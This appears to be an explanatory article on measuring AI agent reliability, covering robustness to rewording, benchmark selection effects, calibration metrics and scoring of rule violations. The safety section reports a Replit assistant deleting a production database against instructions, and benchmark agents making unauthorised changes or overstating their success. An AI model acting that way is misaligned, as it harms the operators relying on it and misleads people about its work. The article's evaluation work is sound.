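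The researchers warn that their changes represent only a subset of the shifts that agents face in practice, where companies migrate databases and update tool libraries. They applied the format changes at medium intensity, and renaming a field is a small change compared with moving to a different booking system, so the ceiling in these results reflects the tests as much as the agents. They would like future benchmarks to let experimenters rename fields, reorder responses and set the fault rate, so that a test can match the conditions an agent will meet.

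Robustness showed no systematic relationship with GAIA's three difficulty levels. Agents lost about the same proportion of their performance on easy tasks as on hard ones, and Rabanser and colleagues infer that robustness is largely separate from task complexity. That seems plausible, but splitting 165 tasks into three groups makes each ratio noisier, so a modest relationship could easily go undetected.

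### Wording matters more for some tasks than for others

Sensitivity to prompts is an old problem. *Dreaming Up Authors* (2026), a study of how often language models invent authors for academic papers, cites work on it by Zhao and colleagues (2021) and Lu and colleagues (2022). The researchers also tested DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model, with three versions of the prompt that kept the same task and worked examples. They used 1,004 papers from eight disciplines and set the temperature to zero. The average rate of invented authors changed little between versions, and under all three the model invented fewer authors for papers with more citations.

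Performance was much less stable in marking student work. In *Machine–human agreement in marking undergraduate assignments*, Corsi, Abo-Tabik and colleagues (2026) had three frontier models mark 761 psychology assignments from three British universities. How well a model agreed with the human markers depended on the combination of model, prompt and institution, so a university can't assume that a prompt that worked elsewhere will work on its own assignments. Corsi and colleagues conclude that testing in a single setting overstates how ready these models are for use.

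One difference between the two tasks is that a paper's authors are a matter of record, while two lecturers may reasonably give the same essay different marks. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) offers some evidence that this difference matters. The researchers switched six components of text-classification prompts on or off, which gave 2⁶ = 64 versions, and ran these through seven open models. For every model except Mistral 7B, classifications varied significantly more across versions on texts that had divided the human annotators.

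If that holds more widely, some apparent fragility occurs because the task has no clear answer, and a company could have a person decide the cases where different wordings of a prompt produce different answers. The evidence is limited because the seven models are small, with at most 27 billion parameters, and adding or removing part of a prompt changes more than its phrasing.

Unclear answers can't be the whole explanation either, because agents still lost accuracy when GAIA's questions were reworded, and GAIA's answers are short facts. An agent also has many more chances to make a mistake than a model that answers in one step.

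### An unchanged average can hide changed results

*Dreaming Up Authors* compared average rates, and the robustness ratio does the same with accuracy. An average can stay level while the individual results move around underneath it. Suppose an agent solves 60 of 100 tasks as written and 60 after rewording, but not the same 60:

| | Solved after rewording | Failed after rewording |
|---|---|---|
| **Solved as written** | 40 | 20 |
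| **Failed as written** | 20 | 20 |

The ratio is 60/60 = 1, a perfect score, even though the result changed on 40 tasks. If a company had identified the 60 tasks the agent could do and assigned it only those, a third would fail when staff phrased them differently.

Counting the tasks whose results changed would reveal this, but the count needs a correction because results also vary between identical runs. The erratic agent from earlier, which has a 60% chance of success on every task, gives different results on an average of 2 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 48% of tasks between two runs with the same wording. So 40 changes out of 100 might be ordinary variation.

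Running each wording several times makes it possible to separate the two. Let p be the agent's chance of solving a task as written and q its chance after rewording. Two runs with different wordings disagree with probability p(1 − q) + q(1 − p). Two runs with the same wording disagree with probability 2p(1 − p) or 2q(1 − q), depending on which wording it is, and the average of these is p(1 − p) + q(1 − q). Subtracting that average leaves only the effect of the wording:

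p(1 − q) + q(1 − p) − p(1 − p) − q(1 − q) = (p − q)²

This quantity averages 0 over all tasks for the erratic agent, whose chances of success don't depend on the wording. It averages 0.40 in the example with the table if repeated runs of a task with the same wording always give the same result. The Princeton researchers already have most of the data for such a comparison, because they have five runs and five paraphrases of every task.

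Averaging over several paraphrases can also hide failures on particular wordings. If an agent fails exactly one of five wordings on every task, its average accuracy is 80%, but it solves no task in all five. A user who happens to choose the failing wording gets no benefit from the other four. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) lists earlier research motivated by this concern, including a 2024 paper by Cao and colleagues on how models perform with the worst prompt.

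The cap at 1 also distorts the ratio when a change has no effect. Measured accuracy will then rise by chance about as often as it falls. The cap lowers every ratio above 1 to exactly 1 but leaves ratios below 1 unchanged, so the expected score is below 1.

The distortion is largest when every task has the same chance of success. If an agent has a 60% chance on each of τ-bench's 26 tasks and researchers run every task five times in each condition, its expected ratio is about 0.96 even when the change makes no difference. On GAIA's 165 tasks, it is about 0.98. The distortion is larger for weak agents because the same amount of noise is larger relative to their accuracy. With a 17% chance of success, the expected ratio on τ-bench falls to about 0.90.

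Noise of this size is too small to explain scores near 0.8 for agents that solve most of their tasks. But it can easily explain the difference between 0.96 and 1, and it may also explain a weak agent's score of 0.9.

The cap also hides real gains. If a clearer wording raises an agent's accuracy from 60% to 72%, the uncapped ratio is 1.2 but the reported ratio is 1. That agent's accuracy depends on phrasing, which a user would want to know. Reporting the uncapped ratio with its margin of error would solve both problems. The Princeton study's charts have error bars, but these are also capped at 1.

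### Humanity's First Exam

Google DeepMind's *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), released on 24 November 2026, scores models on groups of closely related questions, so a success on one question can't cancel out a failure on another. Its 544 text and image prompts, which most people find easy, form 136 families, each with an original prompt and three variants. One prompt shows a group of coffee mugs and asks how many of those at the front have no steam rising from them. Another shows a neon sign and asks for the colour of the third letter in each word. The models answer without tools or a scaffold, so the results concern the model alone.

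The variants can change the objects or the layout as well as the wording, as Faisal (2026) explains in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*. The correct answer may change too, and one picture may be harder to read than another, so a failure on a single variant doesn't prove that an irrelevant detail caused the error. But it does show that someone who has seen a model count the mugs correctly in one picture can't assume it will do so in the next.

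Family pass@4 measures whether a model can succeed somewhere in a family, and family pass^4 whether it succeeds throughout. Kelly and colleagues call the difference the Family Reliability Gap. They tested 18 models, with these results for the top five:

| Measure | Top five models |
|---|---|
| Accuracy on a single attempt (pass@1) | 96% to 98% |
| Family pass@4 | 100% |
| Family pass^4 | 80.5% to 92.4%, average 85.8% |

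Faisal identifies the model with 92.4% as OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. Its gap of 7.6 percentage points is the smallest of the 18, and the largest is 80.1 points. Among 12 representative models from Google, OpenAI and Anthropic, family pass^4 went as low as 18.6%, while family pass@4 never fell below 98.5%. Even the weaker models succeeded at least once in nearly every family, so a test that counts one success in four as a pass would hardly distinguish them from the best.

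The top models' errors are spread across many families rather than concentrated in a few. If these models failed some families entirely and solved the rest, their family pass^4 would equal their single-attempt accuracy of 96% to 98%, but it is much lower. Their family pass@4 of 100% also means that they got at least one answer right in every family. The top-five model with the lowest family score gets at most about 4% of answers wrong but misses 19.5% of the families, so at most about a fifth of its answers in those families can be wrong. It answers most prompts in these families correctly and either fails on one variant or makes occasional errors on several.

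A model that attempts each of four prompts once must get at least a quarter of them wrong to miss the family. It could miss the family with only a fifth of its answers wrong if the family score also includes repeated runs, and Kelly and colleagues say they test consistency over both repeated runs and variants. Family pass^4 would then be stricter than pass^4 on a single prompt, and the two shouldn't appear side by side in a comparison of benchmarks.

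Visual perception accounts for 73% of the wrong answers that remain. Giving the models more reasoning effort, meaning more intermediate steps before an answer, helped far less with visual tasks than with text and symbols. This is probably because a model can recheck a sum or a rule by working through it again, but if it has misread the picture, further steps build on the same mistake.

### How the exam chose its questions

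Kelly and colleagues started from failures that people had shared on X and Reddit, then wrote new prompts of the same kinds. Each of these prompts had to be easy to explain and solvable without expertise, and a failure on it had to look absurd. Between May and June 2026, they ran every candidate four times on each of five models and kept only the prompts that drew at least one wrong answer. The models were OpenAI's GPT-5.5, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7, and the Pro and Flash-Lite versions of Google's Gemini 3.1.

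The researchers discarded every candidate prompt that all five models answered correctly each time, so a single failure in twenty attempts was enough for a prompt to qualify. If every model had only a 5% chance of failing a prompt on any attempt, the probability of at least one failure would be 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 64%. The exam therefore includes both prompts that models usually fail and prompts that one model failed once. Because of this selection, the scores don't estimate how often a model gets simple questions wrong in general, and that rate is probably lower.

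The selection also complicates any claim about progress. Google's *We're launching Humanity's First Exam and a Kaggle hackathon* reports that frontier models made "significant progress" on the exam over the previous six months, but gives no figure. Some improvement would appear even if the models had stayed the same, because a prompt that qualified through one unlucky answer would usually get better answers the next time. Models released after June have a further advantage over the five used as the filter, because nobody selected the questions for being hard for those newer models.

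High scores leave little room for improvement on the current questions, and Google invited the public to submit, by 15 December, new ones that current models still get wrong. This should keep the exam difficult, but each new batch will overrepresent whatever models find hard at the time, so a score on next year's questions won't be comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 92.4%. Measuring progress would require testing old and new models on the same questions, preferably ones chosen without regard to which questions any model got wrong.

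## Can anyone tell in advance when a model will fail?

Warnings of failure make an agent much easier to use when it solves most of its tasks but fails on different ones if the run or the wording changes. A warning before the task starts can prevent a failed attempt, one during the task can cut the attempt short, and one after the agent has finished can stop someone from relying on a bad result. The warning is usually a confidence score between 0 and 1, which should equal the probability of success.

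### Where the confidence figure comes from

The simplest way to get a confidence figure is to ask the model for one. Rabanser and colleagues used a prompt that listed points to consider, such as errors during the run and whether the agent had checked its answer against several sources. If the reply contained no usable number, the software estimated one from how many errors had occurred.

It is easy to ask a model how confident it is, but its answer is also generated text and depends on how the question is phrased. In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) had models estimate whether a proposed code change was correct. Prompting the models to look for bugs first reduced their overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points.

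Researchers can also estimate a model's confidence from its token probabilities, without asking it another question. The model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and researchers can average these over an answer or measure how evenly they are spread across the alternatives. However, the probabilities reflect wording as well as content. In the Feynman experiment, the model divided probability between two correct names for his birthplace. Providers of closed models also generally don't release the full probabilities.

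Agreement between samples avoids that obstacle. It measures how often the model gives the same answer over several runs. This multiplies the compute needed, and it suits questions better than actions, since an airline can't let an agent issue the same refund eight times to measure its confidence. It also misses repeated mistakes. The steady agent would have perfect agreement on the 40 tasks it can't solve if it gave the same wrong answer to each one every time.

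### Two agents with almost the same score

Suppose two agents each succeed on 70% of their tasks. One reports a confidence of 0.70 every time. The other reports 0.55 when it succeeds and 0.45 when it fails.

The usual measure of calibration is the expected calibration error (ECE). To calculate it, one sorts the runs into bins by confidence, finds the gap between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and averages the gaps, weighting each bin by its number of runs:

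ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |ȳ_b − c̄_b|

Here n_b is the number of runs in bin b, N is the total, ȳ_b is the bin's success rate and c̄_b its average confidence. The constant agent has an ECE of 0, because it reports 0.70 and succeeds 70% of the time. The other agent always succeeds when it reports 0.55 and always fails when it reports 0.45, so its confidence differs from its success rate by 0.45 in both bins and its ECE is 0.45.

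The choice of bins affects the ECE. If a single bin ran from 0.4 to 0.6, it would hold all of the second agent's runs, with an average confidence of 0.52 and a success rate of 0.70. The ECE would drop to 0.18 even though the agent had not changed.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, measures discrimination. It is the probability that a randomly chosen success has higher confidence than a randomly chosen failure, with ties counting as half. A score of 0.5 means confidence ranks successes above failures no better than chance, and 1 means it separates them perfectly. The constant agent scores 0.5 and the other scores 1.

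The Brier score is the mean squared difference between confidence and outcome, where a success counts as 1 and a failure as 0. The constant agent scores 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21, and the other agent scores 0.45² = 0.2025. Rabanser and colleagues subtract the score from 1, which gives 0.79 and about 0.80, so the two agents look almost identical.

The meteorologist Allan Murphy showed in 1973 how to split the Brier score into parts that reveal the difference:

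Brier score = Σ (n_b / N)(c̄_b − ȳ_b)² − Σ (n_b / N)(ȳ_b − ȳ)² + ȳ(1 − ȳ)

The first term is calibration, which resembles the ECE with squared gaps. The second term, which is subtracted, is resolution, which measures how far the success rates in the bins differ from the overall success rate ȳ. The last term is the uncertainty from the base rate alone, and it is largest when half of all runs succeed. The equation is exact if all runs in a bin have the same confidence.

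| | Always reports 0.70 | Reports 0.55 when right, 0.45 when wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ECE | 0 | 0.45 |
| AUROC | 0.5 | 1 |
| Calibration term | 0 | 0.2025 |
| Resolution | 0 | 0.21 |
| Base-rate uncertainty | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| Brier score | 0.21 | 0.2025 |
| 1 minus the Brier score | 0.79 | 0.80 |

Poor calibration is much easier to repair than poor discrimination. With a record of the second agent's past runs, anyone can convert 0.55 to 1 and 0.45 to 0 to get a perfect forecast. Converting the constant agent's figures doesn't help, because that agent gives the same figure for successes and failures.

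The Brier score is nevertheless popular because an agent can't improve its expected score by exaggerating its confidence. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) gives the expected value of 1 minus the Brier score as 1 − p(1 − p) − (c − p)², where p is the true chance of success and c is the chance the agent reports. If the true chance is 0.7, an agent that reports 0.7 has an expected score of 0.79, and one that reports 0.9 has an expected score of 0.75.

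### Accepting, checking and deferring

A user has three options for each result: accept it, check it, or defer to a person who does the task instead. The best choice depends on what each costs. Suppose an employee needs 5 minutes to check the agent's work and 30 minutes to do the task, and an unnoticed failure takes 100 minutes to put right. If the agent's confidence c is well calibrated and a check catches every failure, the expected costs in minutes are:

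- Accept: 100(1 − c)
- Check, and redo the task if the agent failed: 5 + 30(1 − c)
- Defer: 30

Accepting is best above a confidence of about 0.93, and deferring is best below about 0.17. In between, the employee should check the result, which for both of the agents above means checking everything. This is the right decision for the constant agent, but it wastes a great deal of time with the other agent until someone converts its confidence figures. The employee can then accept 70% of the results without checking them and do the other 30% of the tasks themselves.

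Selective prediction means accepting a model's most confident results and setting the rest aside. If the aim is to automate as much as possible at a given accuracy, only the ranking of results by confidence matters. Consider another agent with 70% accuracy. Out of 100 tasks, it reports a confidence of 0.9 on 40 and solves 36 of them, reports 0.7 on 40 and solves 28, and reports 0.3 on 20 and solves 6.

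| Lowest confidence accepted | Share of tasks accepted | Accuracy on accepted tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 40% | 90% |
| 0.7 | 80% | 80% |
| 0.3 | 100% | 70% |

With the constant agent, accuracy would stay at 70% whatever share of tasks the user accepted. The agent in the table has an AUROC of 0.77 and a Brier-based score of 0.84. The best of the 15 agents on Princeton University's tracker has 0.75 and 0.84, so the table roughly shows what that agent offers. Such an agent would be useful for sorting work into tasks to accept and tasks to check, but a company that needed 99% accuracy would still have to check everything.

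### Princeton's predictability results

Most of the 15 agents fall well short of that. On the Princeton tracker, their ECE ranges from 0.07 to 0.64, with a median of 0.26, and their AUROC ranges from 0.54 to 0.75, with a median of 0.65. The most accurate agent solves 80% of its tasks and has one of the top three Brier-based scores, 0.81, but its AUROC of 0.54 is tied for the lowest with an agent that solves 28%. The most accurate agent is a real example of the constant agent, since it usually succeeds but its confidence is almost no help in finding the failures.

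A company that had measured an agent's accuracy, A, could use A as the forecast for every task instead of the agent's own figures. That constant forecast gets a Brier-based score of 1 − A(1 − A), or 0.84 for the most accurate agent. On the tracker's figures, only three of the 15 agents forecast better than the constant based on their own accuracy. The other twelve forecast worse, at least until someone recalibrates their answers.

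Rabanser and colleagues found that calibration has improved noticeably in recent models, especially Anthropic's Claude models. They suspect that developers now train for it but can't confirm this because the training methods are secret. Higher accuracy may also explain part of the gain, since an agent that is always confident becomes better calibrated as it succeeds more often.

Every agent was still severely overconfident on τ-bench, and only the newer Claude models showed modest improvement. Agents were better calibrated on GAIA, where only Claude Opus 4.7 was consistently underconfident. Some of the apparent overconfidence on τ-bench came from faulty answer keys, which make a rightly confident agent look overconfident. Removing the tasks with faulty keys improved predictability for almost every agent.

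Discrimination has generally improved on τ-bench but not on GAIA, where some of the latest models do worse than their predecessors. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that τ-bench's limited set of actions makes success easier to judge, and that the agent may get clues about whether it is succeeding from the simulated customer's replies. Difficulties are harder to foresee on the open web, which agents use in GAIA.

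Confidence is currently more useful on GAIA than on τ-bench, even though discrimination has improved on τ-bench and stalled on GAIA. For most models on τ-bench, selective prediction (accepting only the most confident results) was no better than accepting results at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 achieved even modest gains. On GAIA, most models had some ability to tell their correct results from their incorrect ones, and Gemini 2.5 Flash, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 did particularly well. The τ-bench curves are also noisy, because its 26 tasks provide few failures to rank.

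### Forecasts before the first step

The Princeton agents rated their work after finishing it. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) asked models to estimate their chance of success before attempting each of 1,140 short Python programming tasks. They switched off the models' reasoning, because a reasoning model could solve the task in hidden steps before giving its forecast. Every model overestimated its success rate, though most were better than chance at telling the tasks they could solve from those they couldn't. Newer and larger models were generally no better at telling them apart, except within the Claude family.

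They then tested whether such forecasts lead to good decisions. They offered each model a series of nine contracts, each paying $1 for a working program and costing $1 for a failed one. They chose tasks so that the model could solve half of them. Accepting every contract would therefore earn nothing on average, while a perfect forecaster would earn 50 cents per contract offered.

GPT-4.1 hardly lowered its forecasts as its failures accumulated, and it made almost no profit. By the fifth contract, Claude 3.5 Sonnet was accepting only about half the time, and its profit rose. Its AUROC had not improved, so it became more cautious without getting better at identifying which tasks it would fail. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' choices were roughly rational given their own estimates, though those estimates were too high. This suggests that the stated figures reflect whatever guides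 the models' decisions.

An agent's outcome consistency limits how accurately even an ideal forecaster can predict its results. If the agent has a chance p of solving a task, the best forecast before the run is p, and its expected squared error is p(1 − p). Averaged over all tasks, this error equals (1 − true outcome consistency) / 4. The erratic agent has a 60% chance on every task, so no forecast made in advance can have an expected Brier-based score above 0.76, while a perfect score is possible for the steady agent.

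The limit is 0.91 at the Princeton agents' median consistency, which is about 0.63 after correction for the small number of runs. The agents' median Brier-based score is only 0.74, even though they made their forecasts after the run, when they had more information. Randomness between runs is therefore not the main reason for their poor forecasts.

### Does confidence improve during a task?

In another experiment, Barkan and colleagues tested whether forecasts improve as agents work through a task. They asked ten models to estimate their chance of success after every tool call on 499 software repair tasks from the benchmark SWE-bench Verified. Only four of the ten were significantly better at telling success from failure at the end than after the first step. The Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked.

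Kaddour and colleagues found much the same with later models on 100 harder tasks from SWE-bench Pro. They asked one copy of a model, which could read the code but not run or change it, to forecast whether a second copy would succeed. A third copy reviewed the finished code change.

| Model | Actual success rate | Average estimate after review | AUROC before the attempt | AUROC after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
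| GPT-5.2-Codex | 35% | 73% | 0.62 | 0.58 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 22% | 77% | 0.53 | 0.51 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 27% | 61% | 0.64 | 0.55 |

For all three models, the forecasts made before the attempt distinguished successes from failures slightly better than the reviews did. The differences are not statistically significant, but surprisingly, seeing the finished work didn't help. Kaddour and colleagues think a plausible-looking change reassures the reviewer. In one case, a model gave a task a 45% chance of success because the right name for a browser setting was hard to find, then raised this to 82% after seeing a tidy solution, which failed.

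Estimates made partway through fell for successes and failures alike. Claude Opus 4.5's average estimate went from 58% a quarter of the way through to 37% at halfway and 17% at three quarters. Its ECE improved from 0.31 to 0.19 by halfway, simply because the average had moved closer to the true success rate of 27%. Over the same stretch, its AUROC fell from 0.62 to 0.52, so its estimates got worse at distinguishing successes from failures while their calibration improved.

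Telling the reviewer to hunt for bugs cut GPT-5.2-Codex's ECE from 0.42 to 0.30. Standard statistical recalibration of the original estimates cut it to 0.01, so the bug hunt gave this model no benefit that recalibration couldn't. The recalibrated estimates would still be poor at identifying bad code, because recalibration leaves the AUROC at 0.58. For Gemini and Claude, the bug hunt lowered confidence more on failed changes than on successful ones, although these gains could be due to chance.

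Failures are easier to predict on research tasks, but only at the very end. In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) had five models search the web for answers to difficult questions and report their confidence at every step. They used only open models because they also needed to record token probabilities. Stated confidence at the last step had an average AUROC of 0.85 and beat every measure based on token probabilities in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. For two of the models, they also measured agreement across eight attempts. Stated confidence usually beat agreement too, except on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, where one of the agreement measures did better for both models.

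Halfway through a run, no signal from a single run had an average AUROC above 0.60, and even at 90% all were below 0.70. Li and colleagues attribute this to agents changing their line of search, which happened in 87% of runs on the English web-browsing benchmark, 8.5 times per run on average. An early signal therefore often described a search that the agent later abandoned. In one successful run, confidence fell from 70% to 55% over the first four searches, then rose to 85% when the agent opened the right page. The researchers recommend letting such agents finish and using the final confidence to decide whether to start again.

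The large gap between 0.85 here and 0.51 to 0.58 for the code reviews probably has to do with what the model can check. A web-research question often lists several clues, and the agent can check whether its answer fits them all. A code reviewer can't see the tests that the change has to pass. The reviewers also saw only the finished change, while the research agents could see their whole search.

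Hathidara points out that confidence can achieve a high AUROC by reflecting how easy the task is or how far the run has progressed, as well as how well the particular attempt is going. In his experiments with Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, a predictor given only the step number and output length reached an AUROC of 0.79 to 0.86, while the model's stated confidence was close to chance. After training for calibrated confidence, the model's confidence identified from the first step which tasks it would fail. It was much less able to distinguish good attempts from bad ones at the same task, which is the information a user needs when deciding whether to try again.

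### The newest models

Newer models still overrate their work on long tasks. *OWE-Bench* (Cole, Dimakis and colleagues, 2026) gave 14 frontier models engineering problems, such as designing an electric aircraft or speeding up a database, with 4 to 18 hours for each. The agents could test their solutions on some cases, and the researchers then scored the solutions on hidden ones. On average, scores were 18 percentage points lower on the hidden cases and the agents' forecasts of their hidden scores were 21 points too high, so the agents seem to have made no allowance for the drop.

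The choice of tasks probably makes this figure worse. Cole and colleagues rejected any task on which a frontier agent already scored well, so the benchmark favours problems that are harder for agents than they look. Overconfidence might be lower if the same agents did ordinary engineering work.

The errors are smaller on shorter tasks. In *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026), GPT-5.5 estimated whether it could complete 46 command-line tasks from the benchmark Terminal-Bench. Its estimates had an ECE of 0.19 and a Brier score of 0.19 (0.81 on the Princeton scale). *System1-Arena* (2026) compared models on 13 kinds of decision and found that Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest accuracy, 81.1%, and the lowest Brier score. More reasoning made four open models more accurate but did not necessarily improve their calibration.

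Agents can also be too pessimistic about their own speed. Ofengenden and Andriushchenko (2026), in *AgentTime*, asked agents to predict how long a task would take them, and most predictions were too long. People tend to underestimate how long tasks will take. A single correction for optimism would therefore not fix all of an agent's forecasts about itself.

### Prediction from outside

José Hernández-Orallo and colleagues have developed assessors, separate models that predict whether a given model will answer a given question correctly. In *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), they rated each question on 19 scales for the knowledge and thinking it demands. They then trained a random forest, a method that combines many decision trees, on a model's past results to learn which combinations of demands led to failure.

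This assessor needs only the ratings of a new question, so it can make a forecast before the model starts answering. Its AUROC was highest for GPT-4o, at 0.88, and its calibration was nearly perfect. Small models were harder to predict. Because people can understand what the scales measure, the ratings can also help explain why a failure is likely. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) uses the same kind of ratings to train predictors that estimate the risk of an error before a model generates its answer.

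The assessor's AUROC of 0.88 can't be fairly compared with the agents' own 0.54 to 0.75. The assessor's questions came from many benchmarks of very different difficulty, which makes it easier to separate likely successes from likely failures than within one benchmark. The result also applies to questions similar to those the assessor had learned from. An agent's success also depends on websites and tools, which ratings of the task don't cover. Rabanser and colleagues add that trained predictors need labelled results and work for only one model, so a company would have to collect new results whenever it changed models.

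Using a different language model as the reviewer is simpler but doesn't eliminate overconfidence. Kaddour and colleagues had models judge their own code changes and those of other companies' models. GPT-5.2-Codex rated its own changes 23 percentage points higher, while Gemini 3 Pro rated GPT's changes 19 points higher than its own. The reviewer was overconfident in every pairing.

There is much less evidence about whether people can predict when a model will fail. In a 2024 paper in *Nature*, Zhou and colleagues found that people who checked language models' answers to difficult questions frequently overlooked the errors, even though spotting errors afterwards should be easier than predicting them. Rabanser and colleagues say it is an open question whether users perceive an agent's reliability accurately. They suspect that users trust agents too much when the writing is fluent and too little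 after publicised failures. They also propose testing whether people would better judge how much to trust an agent if they saw its measured record instead of its stated confidence.

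## When a model fails, how much damage does it do?

An agent's confidence only weakly predicts whether it will fail, so some failures will reach users. In 2025, an AI assistant from Replit, an online coding platform, deleted a production database (the live data behind a working service) despite instructions not to. Rabanser and colleagues cite the deletion as an example of the gap between benchmark performance and results in practice. Their safety metrics separately measure how often an agent breaks rules and how serious the violations are.

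### Compliance and harm severity

Compliance is the share of runs in which an agent breaks none of the stated rules. The harm severity score covers only the runs with violations. An LLM judge rates each violation as low, medium or high, with weights of 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, and each run takes the weight of its worst violation. The score is 1 minus the average weight across these runs, so a higher score means milder violations.

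Suppose an airline's agent handles 100 requests and breaks a rule in six of them. The worst violation has low severity in four of those requests, medium in one and high in one. Compliance is 0.94. The average severity weight is (4 × 0.25 + 0.5 + 1.0) / 6 = 0.417, so the harm severity score is 0.583.

Compliance counts a broken rule even if it causes no harm. In an example from Rabanser and colleagues, an agent changes a booking without verifying the caller's identity because the caller has volunteered a booking reference. The caller is the real account holder, so the shortcut does no harm. But someone who guessed a reference could get into the account the same way.

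Scoring each run only by its worst violation stops a run with many trivial slips from outweighing a run with one disaster, but it also means that five serious violations in a run count no more than one. The weights are a convention, and the highest is only four times the lowest. Deleting a production database and overcharging a customer could both get a weight of 1.0, and either would count the same as four minor breaches in separate runs.

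### What the combined score hides

These two measures give the combined safety score, for which Rabanser and colleagues cite Kaplan and Garrick (1981):

safety score = 1 − (1 − compliance) × (1 − harm severity score)

The airline's agent scores 1 − 0.06 × 0.417 = 0.975. Agents with very different failures can get the same score:

| Agent | Runs with a violation | Average weight | Safety score | Runs with a high-severity violation, per 1,000 |
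|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent minor violations | 10% | 0.25 | 0.975 | 0 |
| The airline's agent | 6% | 0.417 | 0.975 | 10 |
| Rare serious violations | 2.5% | 1.0 | 0.975 | 25 |

If a low-severity violation costs $20 to fix and a high-severity one costs $20,000, then over 1,000 runs the first agent would cost its owner $2,000 and the third $500,000. An expected value based on those amounts would easily distinguish the two agents. Much of the problem therefore comes from the compressed weights, which a company that knows its own costs could replace.

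Even with better weights, an expected value would be inadequate for rare, severe events. Expected loss is a sensible guide for a company that runs many tasks and can absorb each loss, but a poor one if a single failure could ruin the company or injure someone, because savings on other runs don't undo that. The average also has to come from observed runs. If an agent deletes a database once in 1,000 runs, there is only a 12% chance of seeing it happen in a test of 130 runs. If it doesn't happen during the test, the average will be based on milder violations.

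Reporting safety separately from overall reliability, as Rabanser and colleagues do, doesn't solve the problem. The safety score is itself an average, so all three agents in the table would pass a minimum of 0.97 and fail a minimum of 0.98. Setting a separate limit for each severity level, as aviation does, would distinguish them, and the judge's ratings already contain the data needed to do this.

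Rabanser and colleagues also argue that their metrics could have given early warning of the Replit failure. They say that analyzing error severity would have revealed irreversible actions, and that testing with reworded instructions would have shown whether the agent still obeyed the ban on deleting the database. That is plausible, but only if the tests give the agent a database it can delete and repeat the task often enough for a deletion to occur.

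### Rule-breaking in the Princeton study

The study's detailed safety analysis uses τ-bench, the simulated airline service desk. Rabanser and colleagues list four constraints: an agent must not make unauthorised changes, must charge and refund the correct amounts, must verify the customer's identity, and must not let a customer persuade it to break the airline's policies. Under the judge's instructions, an agent does not commit a violation by correctly enforcing policy, for example by refusing to cancel a booking when policy forbids the cancellation.

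Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation. Rabanser and colleagues attribute them to the difficulty of precise numerical reasoning. The newest models from all three developers broke the fewest rules, and frontier models rarely committed high-severity violations. Safety scores improved for almost every agent when the researchers removed the τ-bench tasks with known errors, so some of the apparent violations were due to errors in the benchmark.

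Compliance scores on Princeton University's tracker range from 0.67 to 0.99, with a median of 0.94, so a typical agent breaks a rule in about 6% of runs. Two agents solve nearly the same share of their tasks (80% and 79%), but their compliance scores are 0.99 and 0.94, so the second breaks rules in roughly six times as many runs. Their combined safety scores are closer, at 1.00 and 0.97.

The harm severity scores look surprisingly bad given the finding that high-severity violations are rare. Nine of the 15 scores are below 0.50, and several are near 0.45, which implies an average weight of about 0.55, worse than "medium".

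The two results are compatible because high-severity violations are rare among all runs but fairly common among runs with a violation. An average weight of 0.55 means that 10% of violating runs are high-severity if all the others are medium, or 40% if all the others are low. If an agent breaks a rule in 6% of its runs, high-severity violations occur in 0.6% to 2.4% of all runs. Taking the worst violation in each run also raises the average weight, because a run with three low violations and one high one counts as high.

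The appendix contains another possible explanation, but it works in the wrong direction. The judge uses two prompts. One checks each rule and labels any violation low, medium, high or critical. The other lists every error in the run and scores it from 0 to 10, and the researchers convert these scores to weights:

| Judge's score | Judge's own label | Level after conversion | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
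| 1.5 to 3 | Low | Low | 0.25 |
| 3.5 to 5.5 | Medium | Low | 0.25 |
| 6 to 8 | High | Medium | 0.5 |
| 8.5 to 10 | Critical | High | 1.0 |

The conversion makes errors count for less than the judge's labels suggest. This raises the harm severity score, so the conversion can't explain why so many scores are low. It is also unclear which ratings determine the published scores. The appendix bases the harm severity score on the second prompt, while Princeton University's *Methodology*, a web page that defines the metrics, describes severity levels that the judge assigns to the rule violations themselves.

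The better scores on the tracker are partly an artefact of how it scores agents that break no rules. According to the *Methodology*, such an agent gets a harm severity score of 1. An agent with only low-severity violations would get 0.75. The tracker apparently averages the two benchmarks, so an agent with no violations on one and only low-severity violations on the other would get (1 + 0.75) / 2 = 0.875, which rounds to the tracker's highest score of 0.88.

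Four more agents score between 0.69 and 0.75, and their combined safety scores also fit this pattern. If this pattern holds for them, their violations had an average weight between 0.50 and 0.62 on the benchmark where they broke rules, about the same as for the lower-scoring agents. Only one of the 15 agents would then have violations that were clearly milder than medium on average.

Small differences between these scores mean little. Running each of τ-bench's 26 tasks five times gives 130 runs, so an agent that breaks rules in 6% of them does so in about eight runs. If the judge changed its rating of one of those eight from low to high, the agent's harm severity score on τ-bench would fall by about 0.09.

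### Everyday tasks in ShellBench

*ShellBench* (Koc, Washikar and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger and more recent test that includes safety requirements in ordinary errands, such as choosing a restaurant, answering a clinic about an appointment and checking freight charges. Koc and colleagues tested 12 models on 100 tasks in November 2026. To create the tasks, they grouped more than 10 million requests to personal AI assistants by similarity and took common types from the largest groups. Developers then built a realistic workspace around each type, with a median of 188 files, some of them outdated, contradictory or private. Four people reviewed every task.

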